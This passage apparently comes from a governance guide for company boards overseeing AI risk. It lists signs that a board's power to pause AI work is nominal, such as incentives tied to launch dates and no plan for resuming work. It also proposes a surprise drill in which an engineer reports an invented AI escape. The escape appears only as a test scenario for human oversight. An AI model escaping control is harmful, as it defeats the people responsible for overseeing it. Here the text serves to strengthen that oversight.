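### Signs that the choice exists only on paper

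A director who suspects that nobody acts on the list can look for these signs:

- The minutes mention the risk every quarter, but never a question that managers could not answer on the spot.
- The committee hears about a model when it is ready for release and never during training.
- Staff have recorded dozens of incidents, and none has met the condition for immediate notice.
- The responsible officer's bonus depends on launching on time.
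- The company can name who may order a pause, but not what would have to change before work resumed.
- Nobody in the finance department has ever calculated the cost of a delay.
- The description of the risk has stayed the same for two years while the number of products and agents has doubled.

None of these proves that the board has failed. A committee may have had no reason to delay a model, and the incidents may have been too minor to require immediate notice. A drill gives better evidence. The committee's chair can ask an engineer to report an invented escape on a Saturday night, without warning the managers in between, and time how long the report takes to reach the chair.
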